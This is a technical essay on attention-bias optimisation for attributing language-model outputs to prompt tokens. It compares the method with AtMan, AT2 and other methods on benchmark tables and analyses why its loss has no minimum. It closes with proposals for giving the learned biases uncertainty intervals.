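| Absolute values | 0.50, 0.06, 0.44 | 0.07, 0.32, 0.61 |
| Replace negatives with zero | 0.89, 0.11, 0 | undefined |
| Sigmoid of each bias | 0.45, 0.34, 0.21 | 0.50, 0.32, 0.17 |
| Exponential of each bias | 0.58, 0.29, 0.13 | 0.58, 0.29, 0.13 |

The word "magnitudes" suggests that the scores are absolute values. If so, "of" would score almost as high as "France" in the middle column, although the search lowered the attention to "of". In the last column, "of" would have the highest score.

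The two sets of biases have the same effect on the model, because adding the same number to all the logits leaves the attention weights unchanged. But only the exponential rule gives both sets the same scores.

The loss also has no minimum. Subtracting 1 from every bias doesn't change the target's probability, but it reduces the penalty from $1.55\lambda$ to $0.89\lambda$, and subtracting more reduces it further, so the biases could fall forever. The step limit prevents this in practice, but the final level of the biases then depends partly on when the search stops. This follows from the published loss for a single output token when every token in the prompt has a bias, though Zhang and colleagues do not discuss it.

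The argument doesn't apply to every model. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes the language models GPT-OSS and MiMo-V2-Flash, which add a learned term for each head to the denominator of the softmax. This term acts as an empty slot, so a head can attend to no token at all. Lowering every bias by the same amount would move attention from the tokens to the slot and could change the output.

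### Two other ways to score tokens with attention

AtMan (Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues, 2023), an earlier method, also changes attention, but for one token at a time. It multiplies the token's attention logits by 0.1 in all heads and layers. The token's score is the resulting increase in $-\log p(y\mid x)$. For the prompt "Ben likes to eat burgers and" and the target "fries", "burgers" got the highest score. AtMan needs no gradients, but it takes one forward pass per token plus one for the unchanged prompt.

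Multiplying a logit by 0.1 reduces attention only if the logit is positive. A logit of −3 becomes −0.3, which raises the token's unnormalized attention weight from 0.05 to 0.74. Adding a negative bias instead lowers the token's weight whatever its logit was. Deiseroth and colleagues found that suppressing single tokens often fails when the input contains redundant information, so they added an option that suppresses similar tokens together.

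AT2, short for Attribution with Attention, uses the model's ordinary attention weights. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, start from the observation that some heads are much more useful for attribution than others. They therefore learn a coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ for head $h$ in layer $\ell$ and score token $i$ as

$$\tau_i = \sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,a_{\ell h}(i),$$

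where $a_{\ell h}(i)$ is the attention weight that the head gives the token, averaged over the tokens of the response. Suppose one head gives "France" a weight of 0.6 and "of" a weight of 0.1, while a second gives them 0.1 and 0.7. With coefficients of 2 and 0.1, the scores are 1.21 for "France" and 0.27 for "of".

Cohen-Wang and colleagues learn the coefficients from 2,000 training examples. They run the model on 32 random ablations of each example, removing each token with 50% probability. They then choose the coefficients that maximize the correlation between the summed scores of the remaining tokens and a transformation of the model's probability of producing the original response. Training takes about 64,000 forward passes. Scoring a new prompt then takes less than half the time of one forward pass, because AT2 needs almost nothing besides the attention weights.

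Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated AT2 on three language models, with tasks that included summarising news and answering questions from documents. It consistently did better than gradients and plain averages of attention weights, and about as well as LIME-style surrogates that needed many ablations for each prompt.

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, found AT2 less accurate than their own method. They suggest this is because the important heads may differ between tasks and because attention spreads out when several passages could each produce the response. The evidence on the first explanation is mixed. Cohen-Wang and colleagues got similar results whether they trained the coefficients on the target task or on a general dataset.

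### The hidden-message test

To compare ABO with other methods, Zhang and colleagues built prompts in which they could say which tokens should matter. Each prompt contains system instructions, a long irrelevant passage, a secret message somewhere inside it and a question about the message. The message gives a password made up for the test, so the model can't know it from training. The researchers first check that the model answers correctly, then compute attribution scores for the password token in the answer. The measure is

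$$\text{Hit Ratio} = \frac{\text{score on instructions, secret message and question}}{\text{total score}} .$$

A method that ignored the irrelevant passage would have a Hit Ratio of 100%. The measure doesn't show how the score divides among the three relevant parts. For each length, the researchers averaged the results over message positions from 10% to 90% of the way through the text. They ran everything three times but reported no error bars.

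The table shows the Hit Ratio in percent for a single output token. It includes AtMan, AT2, two gradient scores, TokenSHAP and TDD. TokenSHAP estimates Shapley values from random subsets of tokens, and TDD projects the model's internal token vectors onto its vocabulary. DeepSeek-14B is a Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model.

| Method | Llama-2-7B, 1K tokens | Llama-2-7B, 4K | Mistral-7B, 1K | Mistral-7B, 10K | DeepSeek-14B, 1K | DeepSeek-14B, 10K |
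|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 7.50 | 1.88 | 7.20 | 0.72 | 8.20 | 0.82 |
| Gradient norm | 11.49 | 2.28 | 10.22 | 1.17 | 9.35 | 1.43 |
| Input × gradient | 12.20 | 1.68 | 13.58 | 1.81 | 10.27 | 1.45 |
| TDD | 15.57 | 3.37 | 13.28 | 4.39 | 12.71 | 3.51 |
| TokenSHAP | 17.73 | 5.24 | 15.54 | 3.73 | 16.73 | 3.81 |
| AtMan | 19.94 | 4.34 | 20.22 | 3.12 | 18.88 | 2.83 |
| AT2 | 21.15 | 6.62 | 20.43 | 5.59 | 21.76 | 4.99 |
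| ABO | 41.75 | 18.83 | 45.34 | 15.43 | 38.89 | 15.44 |

ABO scores highest for every model and length, whether the answer has one token or several, and leads the next-best method by 6.6 to 25.4 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues describe the improvement as 10 to 30%. On Llama-2-7B, for answers of several tokens, ABO scores 38.32% at 1,000 tokens and 14.49% at 4,000, compared with 15.37% and 4.41% for AT2, the next-best method.

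Even so, more than half of ABO's total score falls on irrelevant text at 1,000 tokens, and more than 80% at 4,000. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that there is ample room for improvement.

They interpret the drop with length as a sign that attribution methods become less accurate on long prompts. But the Hit Ratio falls with length even if a method separates relevant from irrelevant tokens equally well, because longer prompts have more irrelevant tokens. The figures for equal scores imply that Llama-2-7B's prompts have about 75 relevant tokens at every length. From 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, the ratio of the average relevant token's score to the average irrelevant token's score rises from 8.8 to 12.1 for ABO and from 3.3 to 3.7 for AT2, but falls from 3.1 to 2.4 for AtMan.

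So, per token, ABO separates the message from the surrounding text slightly better in the longer prompts, and AT2 does no worse. Heatmap readers still face the problem Zhang and colleagues describe, because thousands of small scores can add up to most of the total.

The rule for negative scores is missing, so part of the difference between methods could come from the normalisation. AT2's coefficients can be negative, and AtMan gives a token a negative score if suppressing it makes the target more probable. Taking absolute values would count negative scores on irrelevant tokens as misplaced importance, while setting those scores to zero would raise the Hit Ratio.

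### Pruning and replacing tokens

A second test depends only on how a method ranks the tokens. Zhang and colleagues used questions whose answers require facts from several documents, removed the lowest-scoring tokens and checked whether the model still answered correctly. The table gives Qwen3-14B's accuracy in percent.

| Method | 10% removed | 50% | 90% | 95% | 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 80.5 | 79.6 | 41.0 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
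| AtMan | 81.8 | 80.9 | 54.1 | 34.1 | 9.1 |
| AT2 | 82.1 | 81.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 | 9.5 |
| ABO | 82.3 | 81.7 | 65.1 | 51.2 | 15.6 |

The methods perform similarly until most of the text is removed. With 95% removed, ABO leads AT2 by 15 percentage points. The lead is 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B and 14.5 on a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. ABO's ranking thus often identifies a small set of tokens that is enough to answer the question. The test doesn't show that the model needs each of the retained tokens, or that a token with twice the score matters twice as much.

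Removing or replacing the highest-scoring tokens gives more direct evidence. Zhang and colleagues took prompts known to produce toxic text and replaced with spaces the tokens that scored highest for toxic target words. Average toxicity fell from 0.53 to 0.24 with ABO and to 0.28 with AT2. In another experiment, they replaced the token that scored highest for a sentiment with the word "positive" or "negative". Replacing ABO's top-scoring token with "negative" led to negative continuations for 89.7% of neutral prompts, compared with 80.2% for TokenSHAP's top-scoring token and 53.6% with no replacement.

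Both results suggest that ABO finds influential places in a prompt. The sentiment result is harder to interpret because inserting the word "negative" may affect the continuation more than losing the original token does.

The paper also reports that attention biases corrected a reasoning model's answers to 45 of 50 maths problems it had got wrong by misreading the question. In one example, 20% of a dance class takes contemporary dance, 25% of the remaining students take jazz, and the rest take hip-hop. The model calculated 25% of the whole class and answered that 55% take hip-hop. After the researchers raised the attention to "remaining", it correctly answered 60%.

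This doesn't test ABO's attributions, because the researchers picked the tokens by hand and set positive biases on them. It shows that a person who knows where a model went wrong can often correct it by changing its attention. The experiment would be more convincing with a comparison in which the model simply tried again or the bias went to random tokens. (One of the printed examples has the same final answer, 605, before and after the correction. The right total is 175 or 705, depending on how one reads "10 times more".)

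### Does a high bias mean that the output needs the token?

Zhang and colleagues describe the biases as "causal by construction". This is correct in the sense that setting a bias is an intervention on the model, and any resulting change in the output is an effect of that intervention. But a bias does not measure dependence, as the experiment with three passwords shows. The model answered "Yin" before the intervention, so it didn't need the second message for its answer. More attention to that message still made "Vin" more probable.

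Cohen-Wang and colleagues define a token's influence as the effect of removing it, which can be small even when the token's bias is high. For example, in the prompt "Paris is lovely in spring. The capital of France is", more attention to "Paris" might make the model more likely to repeat the word, even if it would have answered "Paris" without the first sentence.

A token can also be essential and need little bias because it already has enough attention. Consider a made-up model in which one head's weight $a$ on "France" determines the probability of "Paris":

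$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{5-10a}} .$$

The value of $a$ is 0.9 in one prompt and 0.4 in another. The table compares the effect of removing "France", which sets $a$ to zero, with the upward pressure on its bias when all biases are zero. This pressure is the rate at which $\log p$ rises with the bias, $10(1-p)\,a(1-a)$.

| Attention on "France" | Probability of "Paris" | Loss on removing "France" | Upward pressure on its bias |
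|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.016 |
| 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 1.75 |

At zero, the penalty pushes every bias down with a pressure of $\lambda/4$, which is at least 0.025 for the published range of $\lambda$. In the first prompt, this outweighs the upward pressure of 0.016, so the bias of "France" starts to fall even though the answer depends almost entirely on that word. The biases of the other tokens fall too. Adam takes steps of similar size under weak and strong pressure, so the search at first barely separates "France" from the rest. In the second prompt, the bias rises strongly, although removing the word affects the answer much less.

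This example shows that the two measures can disagree, but it doesn't show how often they do. In the hidden-message test, the models had also answered correctly before the search began, and ABO still separated the relevant tokens better than other methods. Real models have many heads and layers, so a uniform increase in attention may help some heads even when others already give the token enough weight.

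Zhang and colleagues score tokens by the learned bias alone. They argue against adding the model's original attention because heads differ widely, and many attend to a token for its position or its role in the sentence's structure rather than its effect on the output. They often found high scores on words such as "the" and "of" and on sentence breaks in the maps from existing methods. Adding the original attention could bring these patterns back and would require combining numbers on different scales.

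That is a good reason not to add raw attention weights. The bias records how far the search raised or lowered attention to each token while trying to make the target more probable. It doesn't measure a token's total contribution, because it leaves out whatever the token already contributes at its normal level of attention. Zhang and colleagues also describe the bias, less accurately, as the smallest perturbation a token needs to affect the output. By that description, a token with a larger bias would be less influential, because it needs a larger perturbation to have an effect, but ABO treats larger biases as more important.

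Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove the $k$ highest-scoring tokens or sentences and record how much the log-probability of the response falls. This measure could test whether ABO's scores also reflect the output's dependence on the tokens, but Zhang and colleagues do not report it for the hidden-message prompts. Reporting it alongside the bias would show when the output does not depend on a high-scoring token.

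### Biases trained as part of the model

ABO runs a new search for every target token. Herr, Spadaro and Tartaglione (2026), in *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers*, instead train an image classifier to compute attention biases itself. Their aim is to make the classifier faster. At each attention head, the bias of token $k$ is a learned linear function of the vector $x_k$ that represents it at that layer:

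$$b_k = x_k^\top w, \qquad a_{qk} = \frac{e^{s_{qk}}\,e^{b_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_{qj}}\,e^{b_j}} .$$

Here $s_{qk}$ is the ordinary logit between positions $q$ and $k$. Every head in every layer has its own vector $w$, trained with the model's other weights. The factor $e^{b_k}$ scales attention to token $k$ from every position, and a factor of zero removes the token from that head. The same exponential gave unchanged scores in the example with "France", "capital" and "of", so it would be a natural choice for ABO's scores too, though nobody has tested it there.

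The bias is available before the model computes the rest of the attention, so Herr and colleagues can skip tokens with low biases. They kept 90% of the tokens in the first layer and gradually reduced this to 10% in the last. For DeiT-S, a small image classifier, the processing time per image fell from 92 to 63 milliseconds, and accuracy fell from 79.8% to 78.6%.

The model had adapted to the missing tokens during training. When Herr and colleagues trained it with all the tokens and removed those with low biases only afterwards, accuracy fell from 80.2% to 76.9%. The ranking by bias was useful but imperfect, since some of these tokens had still contributed to correct answers.

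The trained biases also follow attention closely, especially in the last layers, where their correlation with a token's average ordinary logit was about 0.98, compared with about 0.5 in the early layers. So they measure how much a token tends to attract attention, which is the component Zhang and colleagues wanted to keep out of ABO's scores.

These biases don't depend on a particular output, so they can't replace ABO's biases in explaining one. In a photograph of a dog beside a cat, each patch has the same biases whether we want to explain the model's high probability for "dog" or its lower probability for "cat". However, they avoid one of ABO's difficulties, because a trained model computes the same biases each time it processes a given image, without a random start or a stopping point.

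In a related method, *AtManRL* (Höth, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) learns an additive attention mask that identifies which tokens in a model's written reasoning are crucial for a correct answer. It then uses the result as a reward in further training, to encourage reasoning that influences the answer. Errors in the token scores would have wider consequences than a misleading heatmap, because the training would change the model to fit them.

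## How could a learned attention bias be given an uncertainty estimate?

ABO's search starts from random biases, so a second run on the same prompt and model can return different scores. Zhang and colleagues expect this variance to be larger where the target token's probability has many local peaks. They leave out error bars because so many would make the tables hard to read. They average summary metrics such as the Hit Ratio over three runs, but don't show how much a single token's score varies between runs.

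Three runs would give a wide 95% confidence interval for the mean. If the values are roughly normal, it extends about 2.5 sample standard deviations to either side.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that future work could train a second model to predict the biases, which would be faster and more consistent. Such a model could return the same scores every time, but the scores would still depend on randomness in its training, which users would no longer see.

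Sarpong and Commey describe attribution methods as deterministic functions of the network and the input, whose uncertainty comes from how the network was trained. They call developing a principled framework for that uncertainty an open problem. ABO doesn't fit this description because its scores also depend on the random start and the number of steps. No published work appears to give intervals for learned attention biases, and the closest evidence comes from masks that other methods learn for images.

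### Restarts of learned image masks

The Meaningful Perturbation method learns which parts of an image to blur. Its standard version always starts from a circular mask that already suppresses the target class. *SAM* (2020) started it from random masks, using five seeds, and measured how similar the first seed's map was to the other four. The maps were more similar for classifiers trained to be robust than for ordinary ones. The variation between runs therefore depends on the network as well as the method, so an error bar measured on one model may not apply to another.

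The mask also depends on when the search stops. In *NeuroMask* (2019), the mask starts as random numbers. By step 600 it concentrates on the relevant part of the image, and later steps refine it. ABO's searches stop much sooner. Step counts aren't comparable across methods, but a mask taken too early would mostly show its starting values.

Zhang and colleagues sensibly start from random biases to avoid favouring any token in advance, but a neutral start still affects the result. *SSplain* (2025), a method for explaining diagnoses of an eye disease in premature babies, compared a uniform starting mask with one that follows the brightness of the image. The uniform start gave less sparse and less smooth explanations and did worse on every measure in the comparison.

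### Derivation: the loss does not determine the biases

The remaining options for ABO are either derivations from its published loss or proposals that nobody has tested on a language model.

If every token that the model attends to has a bias, lowering all the biases together reduces the penalty without changing the output. For any set of biases, there is thus another with the same effect on the model and almost no penalty. It follows that

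$$\inf_\alpha L(\alpha) = -\log\,\sup_\alpha\, p_\alpha(y\mid x) .$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain $\lambda$, so if the search could run forever, the penalty wouldn't affect which tokens receive high biases. The penalty affects the scores only because the search stops after a finite time.

Lowering all the biases together also gives the largest possible reduction in the loss. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens with $\lambda=0.5$ and all biases at zero, the penalty is 250, while $-\log p$ is only 0.1 if the target has a probability of 0.9. Lowering every bias by 2 reduces the penalty by about 190.

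Suppose the biases of 75 relevant tokens rise from zero at full speed, about 0.01 per step, and those of 925 irrelevant tokens fall just as fast. The two groups' biases differ by 1 after 50 steps and by 4 after 200. If exponentials of the biases serve as scores, the relevant tokens hold 18% of the total after 50 steps and 82% after 200. The search separates the tokens perfectly in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from when it stops. Real biases won't all move at full speed, but a Hit Ratio is still hard to interpret without the number of steps.

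The argument changes if a token has no bias, because lowering all the biases then moves attention to that token. This happens when ABO explains an answer of several tokens and the earlier answer tokens have no biases, or when the software gives no bias to a special token such as the start-of-text marker.

One might therefore fix a single token's bias at zero, but the choice of token matters a great deal.

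### Two tokens that can replace each other

Take a model with one attention head and three tokens, A, B and C, with equal logits. A and B carry the value 2 and C carries the value 0. The target's probability is

$$p = \sigma\big(2(a_A+a_B)\big), \qquad a_A = \frac{e^{\alpha_A}}{e^{\alpha_A}+e^{\alpha_B}+1},$$

where $a_A$ and $a_B$ are attention weights and the 1 in the denominator comes from fixing C's bias at 0. Let $\lambda=0.5$. Only the joint share $S=a_A+a_B$ affects the output, so either token can do the work of the other.

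If B's bias is so low that B gets no attention, then $\sigma(\alpha_A)$ equals $S$ and the loss simplifies to

$$-\log\sigma(2S) + 0.5\,S .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\sigma(2S)=0.75$, so $S=\tfrac12\ln 3\approx 0.55$ and $\alpha_A\approx 0.20$. The table compares this with two other settings and leaves out C's penalty, which would add 0.25 to every row.

| Setting | Bias of A | Bias of B | Joint share | Loss |
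|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at zero | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Best equal split | −1.50 | −1.50 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Attention on A | 0.20 | strongly negative | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Attention on B | strongly negative | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

Among points where the two biases are equal, the equal split has the lowest loss, but the loss falls if the biases differ even slightly in either direction. A long enough search will therefore settle on one token, and which one depends on the random start. In one run A would appear to matter and B wouldn't, and in the next it could be the opposite, though their joint share would be 0.55 both times.

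The published settings may not take the search as far as the equal split. Suppose A starts at 0.1 and B at −0.1. Both biases are too high for the penalty, and Adam lowers them at nearly the same speed. After 50 steps, each has fallen by almost 0.5, and the gap between them is still about 0.2. With a constant learning rate, the gap is roughly 0.3 after 200 steps, and the search is still moving toward the equal split. If the starting values were close to zero, both scores would look stable across restarts, because a starting gap of 0.02 would stay near 0.02 for the first 50 steps.

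The example also shows that the choice of which token's bias to fix can decide the explanation. If A's bias is fixed at zero instead of C's, the search can keep lowering the biases of B and C indefinitely. A then ends up with all the attention, and the target's probability approaches 0.88 instead of 0.75. Fixing B's bias gives B all the attention. The fixed token should therefore be one known to be irrelevant, rather than one chosen for convenience.

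Even with C's bias fixed, the loss has no finite minimum, because it keeps falling slightly as the unused token's bias goes to minus infinity. Adding a small quadratic term such as $0.005\,\alpha_i^2$ for each bias would guarantee a minimum, because very negative biases would then raise the loss too. The size of the term would be another setting that affects the scores.

### Five untested routes to an interval

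An interval needs a target quantity, and the published loss has no minimum that could serve as one. The target could instead be either the median score over random starts, with the prompt, $\lambda$, the number of steps and the rule for negative biases all fixed, or the solution of a loss modified to have a minimum, for example by adding a quadratic term.

The table lists five ways to get an uncertainty estimate and the compute each would need for one target token in a 1,000-token prompt. The compute figures are calculated for 200-step searches. Each step counts as two forward passes because, with the model's weights frozen, the backward pass takes about as much compute as the forward pass.

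| Route | What varies | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 restarts | The random start | 8,000 |
| 20 resampled contexts, 3 restarts each | The surrounding text and the random start | 24,000 |
| Laplace approximation | The biases close to one solution | 4,400 |
| Variational distribution, 4 draws per step | The biases in a wider region | 1,600 |
| Comparison with irrelevant tokens | The irrelevant token chosen for comparison | 400 |

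All five keep the network fixed, so model uncertainty would require repeating the search on retrained networks.

### Restarting the search

The simplest option is to repeat the search from different random starts, but this measures only the variation that comes from the optimiser. Running it from 20 starts, for example, and converting the biases to scores by the same rule each time gives 20 scores for each token. As with 20 paraphrases, the 6th and 15th smallest scores mark a 96% interval for the median.

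A mean with a standard deviation would misrepresent the two-token example. If half of the long searches select A, its average attention share is 0.27, a value that no run returns. Plotting the scores would reveal the two groups, but with few restarts one group may not appear. All runs select the same token a quarter of the time with three runs, about 6% of the time with five and 0.2% of the time with ten.

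Restarts don't reveal errors that all the runs share. Every run uses the same penalty and step limit, and short searches from nearby starting values agree because they haven't moved far. A useful check is to repeat the runs with twice as many steps and starting values twice as large. If the interval's width scales with the size of the starting values, it mostly reflects those values.

It is also possible to look for alternative explanations on purpose. *RelEx* (2020), which explains predictions about items linked in a network of relations, learns several masks in sequence. Each new mask $M^{(t)}$ minimises

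$$L\big(M^{(t)}\big) + \Psi\big(M^{(t)}\big) - \alpha_H\sum_{s<t} H\big(M^{(t)},M^{(s)}\big),$$

where $L$ is the prediction loss, $\Psi$ is a penalty on the mask and $H$ is the cross-entropy between two masks, which is large when they differ. In its experiments, at least one of the masks matched the right reason for the prediction.

In the two-token example, the second search would be rewarded for choosing B if the first had chosen A, so two searches could find an alternative that random restarts might miss. But the reward can also produce a different mask when no good alternative exists. One would therefore have to drop the reward term afterwards and keep only solutions whose original loss is close to the best. This would give a range of acceptable scores, but no probability for that range.

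### Changing the surrounding text

Ahn, Grana and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Local Model Explanations Without Model Access*, compute uncertainty intervals for explanations from a fixed sample of a model's inputs and outputs. They resample it many times with replacement and explain the prediction again each time. In simulations, their intervals balanced width and coverage better than those from classical regression or existing Bayesian methods.

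ABO uses only one prompt, so there is no sample to redraw. Estimating uncertainty therefore requires deciding which other contexts the prompt could have had. This is easy for the hidden-message test, where one can keep the instructions, message and question, replace the irrelevant passage with another of the same length, and search again. It is harder for an ordinary prompt because nobody knows in advance which text is irrelevant.

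*Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018) removes a region of a photograph and uses a generative model to fill it with a plausible replacement, based on the rest of the picture. It avoids blurring and random colours because they give the classifier images unlike those it was trained on.

For text, the language model itself can do the job. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, score a prompt token by comparing the probability of the response with what it would be if that token were unknown:

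$$\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{\sum_t p(t\mid x_{\setminus i})\,p(y\mid x_{i\to t})} .$$

Here $x_{i\to t}$ is the prompt with token $t$ in position $i$, and $p(t\mid x_{\setminus i})$ is the model's probability for $t$ given all the other tokens. A language model predicts each token only from those before it, so Shilpika and colleagues use Bayes' rule to account for the later tokens. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.9 after "The capital of France is", and an average probability of 0.1 over the countries that could replace "France", then "France" scores $\log 9\approx 2.2$.

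They also compute the entropy of the replacement distribution, which is high when many tokens would fit. The score is again one number per token. But one could use the replacement probabilities to generate contexts for repeated ABO searches, holding the token of interest fixed.

Each search in a new context also has a new random start, so the results vary with both. Running several starts per context lets us estimate the variance due to the optimiser and subtract it, as with sampling error in retrained networks. The remaining variance is due to the context, and a user can judge from it whether "France" would still matter in similar prompts. As with paraphrases, a prompt may no longer count as similar if the replacement changes the model's answer.

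Contexts of different lengths cause a further problem. With equal logits, a token needs a bias of

$$\log\frac{nS}{1-S}$$

to get an attention share $S$ against $n$ other tokens with zero bias. For a share of 0.55, this is 0.20 against one other token and 7.1 against 1,000. Doubling the context adds 0.69 to the bias without changing the token's role. Real heads already favour some tokens, so the figures will differ, but raw biases from prompts of different lengths shouldn't go into the same interval.

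### The curvature of the loss

The more sharply the loss rises around its minimum, the more tightly it constrains the biases. The Laplace approximation quantifies this by treating $e^{-L(\alpha)}$ as a posterior density and fitting a normal distribution to it at the minimum. The covariance is the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of $L$ at that point. For 1,000 tokens, this matrix has a million entries, which is small by current standards, and one can compute it column by column.

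The published loss $L$ can't give a learned attention bias an uncertainty estimate, because $e^{-L}$ can't be normalized into a probability distribution. As a bias goes to minus infinity, the penalty's contribution to $e^{-L}$ approaches 1 instead of 0, so the integral of $e^{-L}$ is infinite. Fixing one bias doesn't solve this, but adding a quadratic term does. The term acts as a normal prior, and a weight of 0.005 corresponds to a standard deviation of 10.

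In the two-token example, with C fixed and this term added for A and B, the loss has two equally good minima. One is at biases of −0.1 for A and −2.5 for B, and the other is its mirror image. At the first minimum, the Laplace approximation gives standard deviations of about 5 for A and 6 for B, so the 95% credible interval for A runs from about −10 to 10.

The interval is so wide because the data consist of a single output token. The target's probability lies between 0.50 and 0.88 whatever the biases are, so the likelihoods of any two sets of biases differ by a factor of at most 1.8. The prior therefore largely determines the interval.

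The width of the intervals is also arbitrary. Multiplying the loss by 100 doesn't move its minima and barely changes Adam's steps, but it divides the standard deviations by 10. The interval for A then runs from −1.1 to 0.9 and the one for B from −3.7 to −1.2. A reader would conclude that A clearly matters more, although the mirror image fits equally well. The intervals leave out the mirror image because the approximation describes only one of the two minima.

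A statistical model normally sets the scale of its loss, because each observation contributes a known amount. In ABO, however, no random process produced the biases, and the output token isn't a measurement of them. It would be reasonable to report a credible interval as a description of how freely the biases could change without raising the loss much, but not as an estimation error.

If the search stops after only 200 steps, the slope of the loss may still be far from zero, and the approximation would then be centered on a point that is not a minimum. The search would have to run to convergence first.

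### A distribution over biases

Variational inference chooses a family of distributions and searches for the member that best fits the posterior. For ABO, each bias could have a normal distribution with its own mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $s_i$. At every step the search would draw biases $\alpha_i=\mu_i+s_i\epsilon_i$ with random $\epsilon_i$, run the model, and adjust both numbers to minimise

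$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[-\log p_\alpha(y\mid x)\big] + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,\text{prior}).$$

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the learned distribution $q$ has moved from the prior. It would replace ABO's sigmoid penalty.

*Dropout Feature Ranking for Deep Learning Models* (2017) uses an objective of this form to learn how often each feature can be dropped from a network's input. Its loss averages over a training set and divides the divergence by the number of examples $N$, so with 10,000 examples the prior has little weight. An ABO search has only one prompt and one target token, so the prior keeps its full weight and, as with the Laplace approximation, will strongly influence the width of the intervals.

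If a token's bias has no effect on the output, the best choice is to leave its distribution equal to the prior. With a standard normal prior, its 95% interval then runs from −1.96 to 1.96. The interval is wide because the bias could be anything, and only tokens that affect the output get narrower ones. This is awkward because a reader might expect an irrelevant token to have a narrow interval around zero.

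Independent distributions also can't represent the fact that A's bias is high when B's is low, and vice versa. Variational inference with a single normal distribution tends to settle on one solution and give too little probability to the others. Running it from several starting points, or using a mixture of distributions, would reduce the problem but require more computation.

The tools for such a search already exist in research on Bayesian attention, which makes attention weights random in order to estimate the uncertainty of predictions. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Attention Modules*, multiply each unnormalised attention weight by a random factor before rescaling the weights to sum to one:

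$$\tilde a_j = e^{s_j}\,e^{\sigma\epsilon_j-\sigma^2/2}, \qquad \epsilon_j\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1) .$$

The term $-\sigma^2/2$ keeps the average of $\tilde a_j$ at its ordinary value $e^{s_j}$. The random factor acts like $e^{b}$ in the classifier that Herr and colleagues trained, so it amounts to a normally distributed attention bias. ABO's version would instead use one draw per token across all heads and layers. Because the randomness enters through $\epsilon_j$, ordinary gradients can adjust the distribution.

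Fan and colleagues set $\sigma$ by hand for the whole model. This can work well for predictions, and they report better uncertainty estimates than with ordinary attention. But if ABO used the same approach, the user would choose the width of every interval. ABO would instead need to learn a separate $s_i$ for each token.

Some evidence suggests that attention is a good place to put the randomness. Cinquin, Horn and colleagues (2021), in *Pathologies in Priors and Inference for Bayesian Transformers*, trained small transformers on several tasks. On handwritten digits, ordinary training reached 97.9% accuracy. Variational inference over the network's weights, with normal distributions, reached 10.1%, no better than guessing. Inference over the attention weights reached 97.4% or 97.9%, depending on the distribution. The models with random attention were trained that way from the beginning, whereas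 ABO would add it to a finished model.

Pei, Wang and Szarvas (2021) found in *Transformer Uncertainty Estimation with Hierarchical Stochastic Attention* that the way noise is added also matters. Directly sampling the attention weights captured uncertainty on unfamiliar data but reduced accuracy on familiar data. To balance these better, they added a second random step in which the keys attend to a small set of learned reference vectors.

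In *UAT-LITE*, Hossain, Dipta and colleagues (2026) run an already trained classifier several times with dropout, measure how much each token's embedding varies, and multiply the attention logits by a factor that shrinks as this variation grows. Over three tasks, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.107 to 0.096. In the default version, the factor depends on the token that is attending, so an uncertain token spreads its own attention more evenly but doesn't receive less attention from others.

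The token uncertainty in UAT-LITE measures how much dropout disturbs a token's embedding. It is not an uncertainty estimate for an attribution, because a token can have a stable embedding and an unstable attribution score. All four methods improve or describe predictions, but none tests an interval for an attribution score.

### Comparing a token with irrelevant ones

Sometimes a user only needs to know whether a score stands out from the scores that ABO gives to irrelevant text. If a prompt contains 99 tokens known to be irrelevant, their scores form a null distribution. If "France" is no different from those tokens, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the ranking, so it has a 1% chance of coming first.

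A single search provides all the scores for this comparison, so the comparison takes almost no extra computation. It also includes the scatter from random starting values, because the irrelevant tokens started at random values too. If the search has barely changed those values, "France" will not stand out from the irrelevant tokens.

The hidden-message prompts would be a good place to try such an estimate. Zhang and colleagues compare relevant and irrelevant tokens only on average. Telling whether a particular token stands out also requires the spread of the irrelevant tokens' scores, which they don't report.

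A recent study makes a similar comparison with masking. *XU-RS* (2026) attributes a language model's uncertainty about an answer, which it measures as the width of a range of probabilities, to the tokens of a question. To check the top-ranked token $i^*$, it sets that token's embedding to zero and compares the effect with the average over 20 randomly drawn tokens:

$$A = D_{i^*} - \frac{1}{20}\sum_{b=1}^{20} D_{j_b} ,$$

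where $D_i$ is the absolute change in the width. The draws come from words in the question and answer options, and they can include the top-ranked token itself. Some of the 20 will matter for the answer, so a positive $A$ shows that the token has more effect than an average one. Only tokens known to be irrelevant would show what the method returns by chance.

One could get such tokens in ordinary prompts by inserting filler text. But the filler competes for attention and may change the answer, so the search would explain a slightly different prompt. The filler also has to resemble the tokens of interest, so "France" should be compared with irrelevant nouns in similar positions. The test can show that a score is higher than chance would produce, but it gives no interval for how much the score might change on a second run.

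### Why shares and groups may be steadier

Raw biases contain an arbitrary constant, so an interval for a single raw bias partly measures how far all the biases have drifted. The exponential rule avoids this, and it gives shares that one can add up over several tokens. For a group $G$, such as a sentence, the share is

$$s_G = \frac{\sum_{i\in G}e^{\alpha_i}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha_j}} .$$

If the logits were equal, $s_G$ would be the attention the group receives. In a real model, each head starts from different logits, so $s_G$ describes only how the search has reweighted the tokens.

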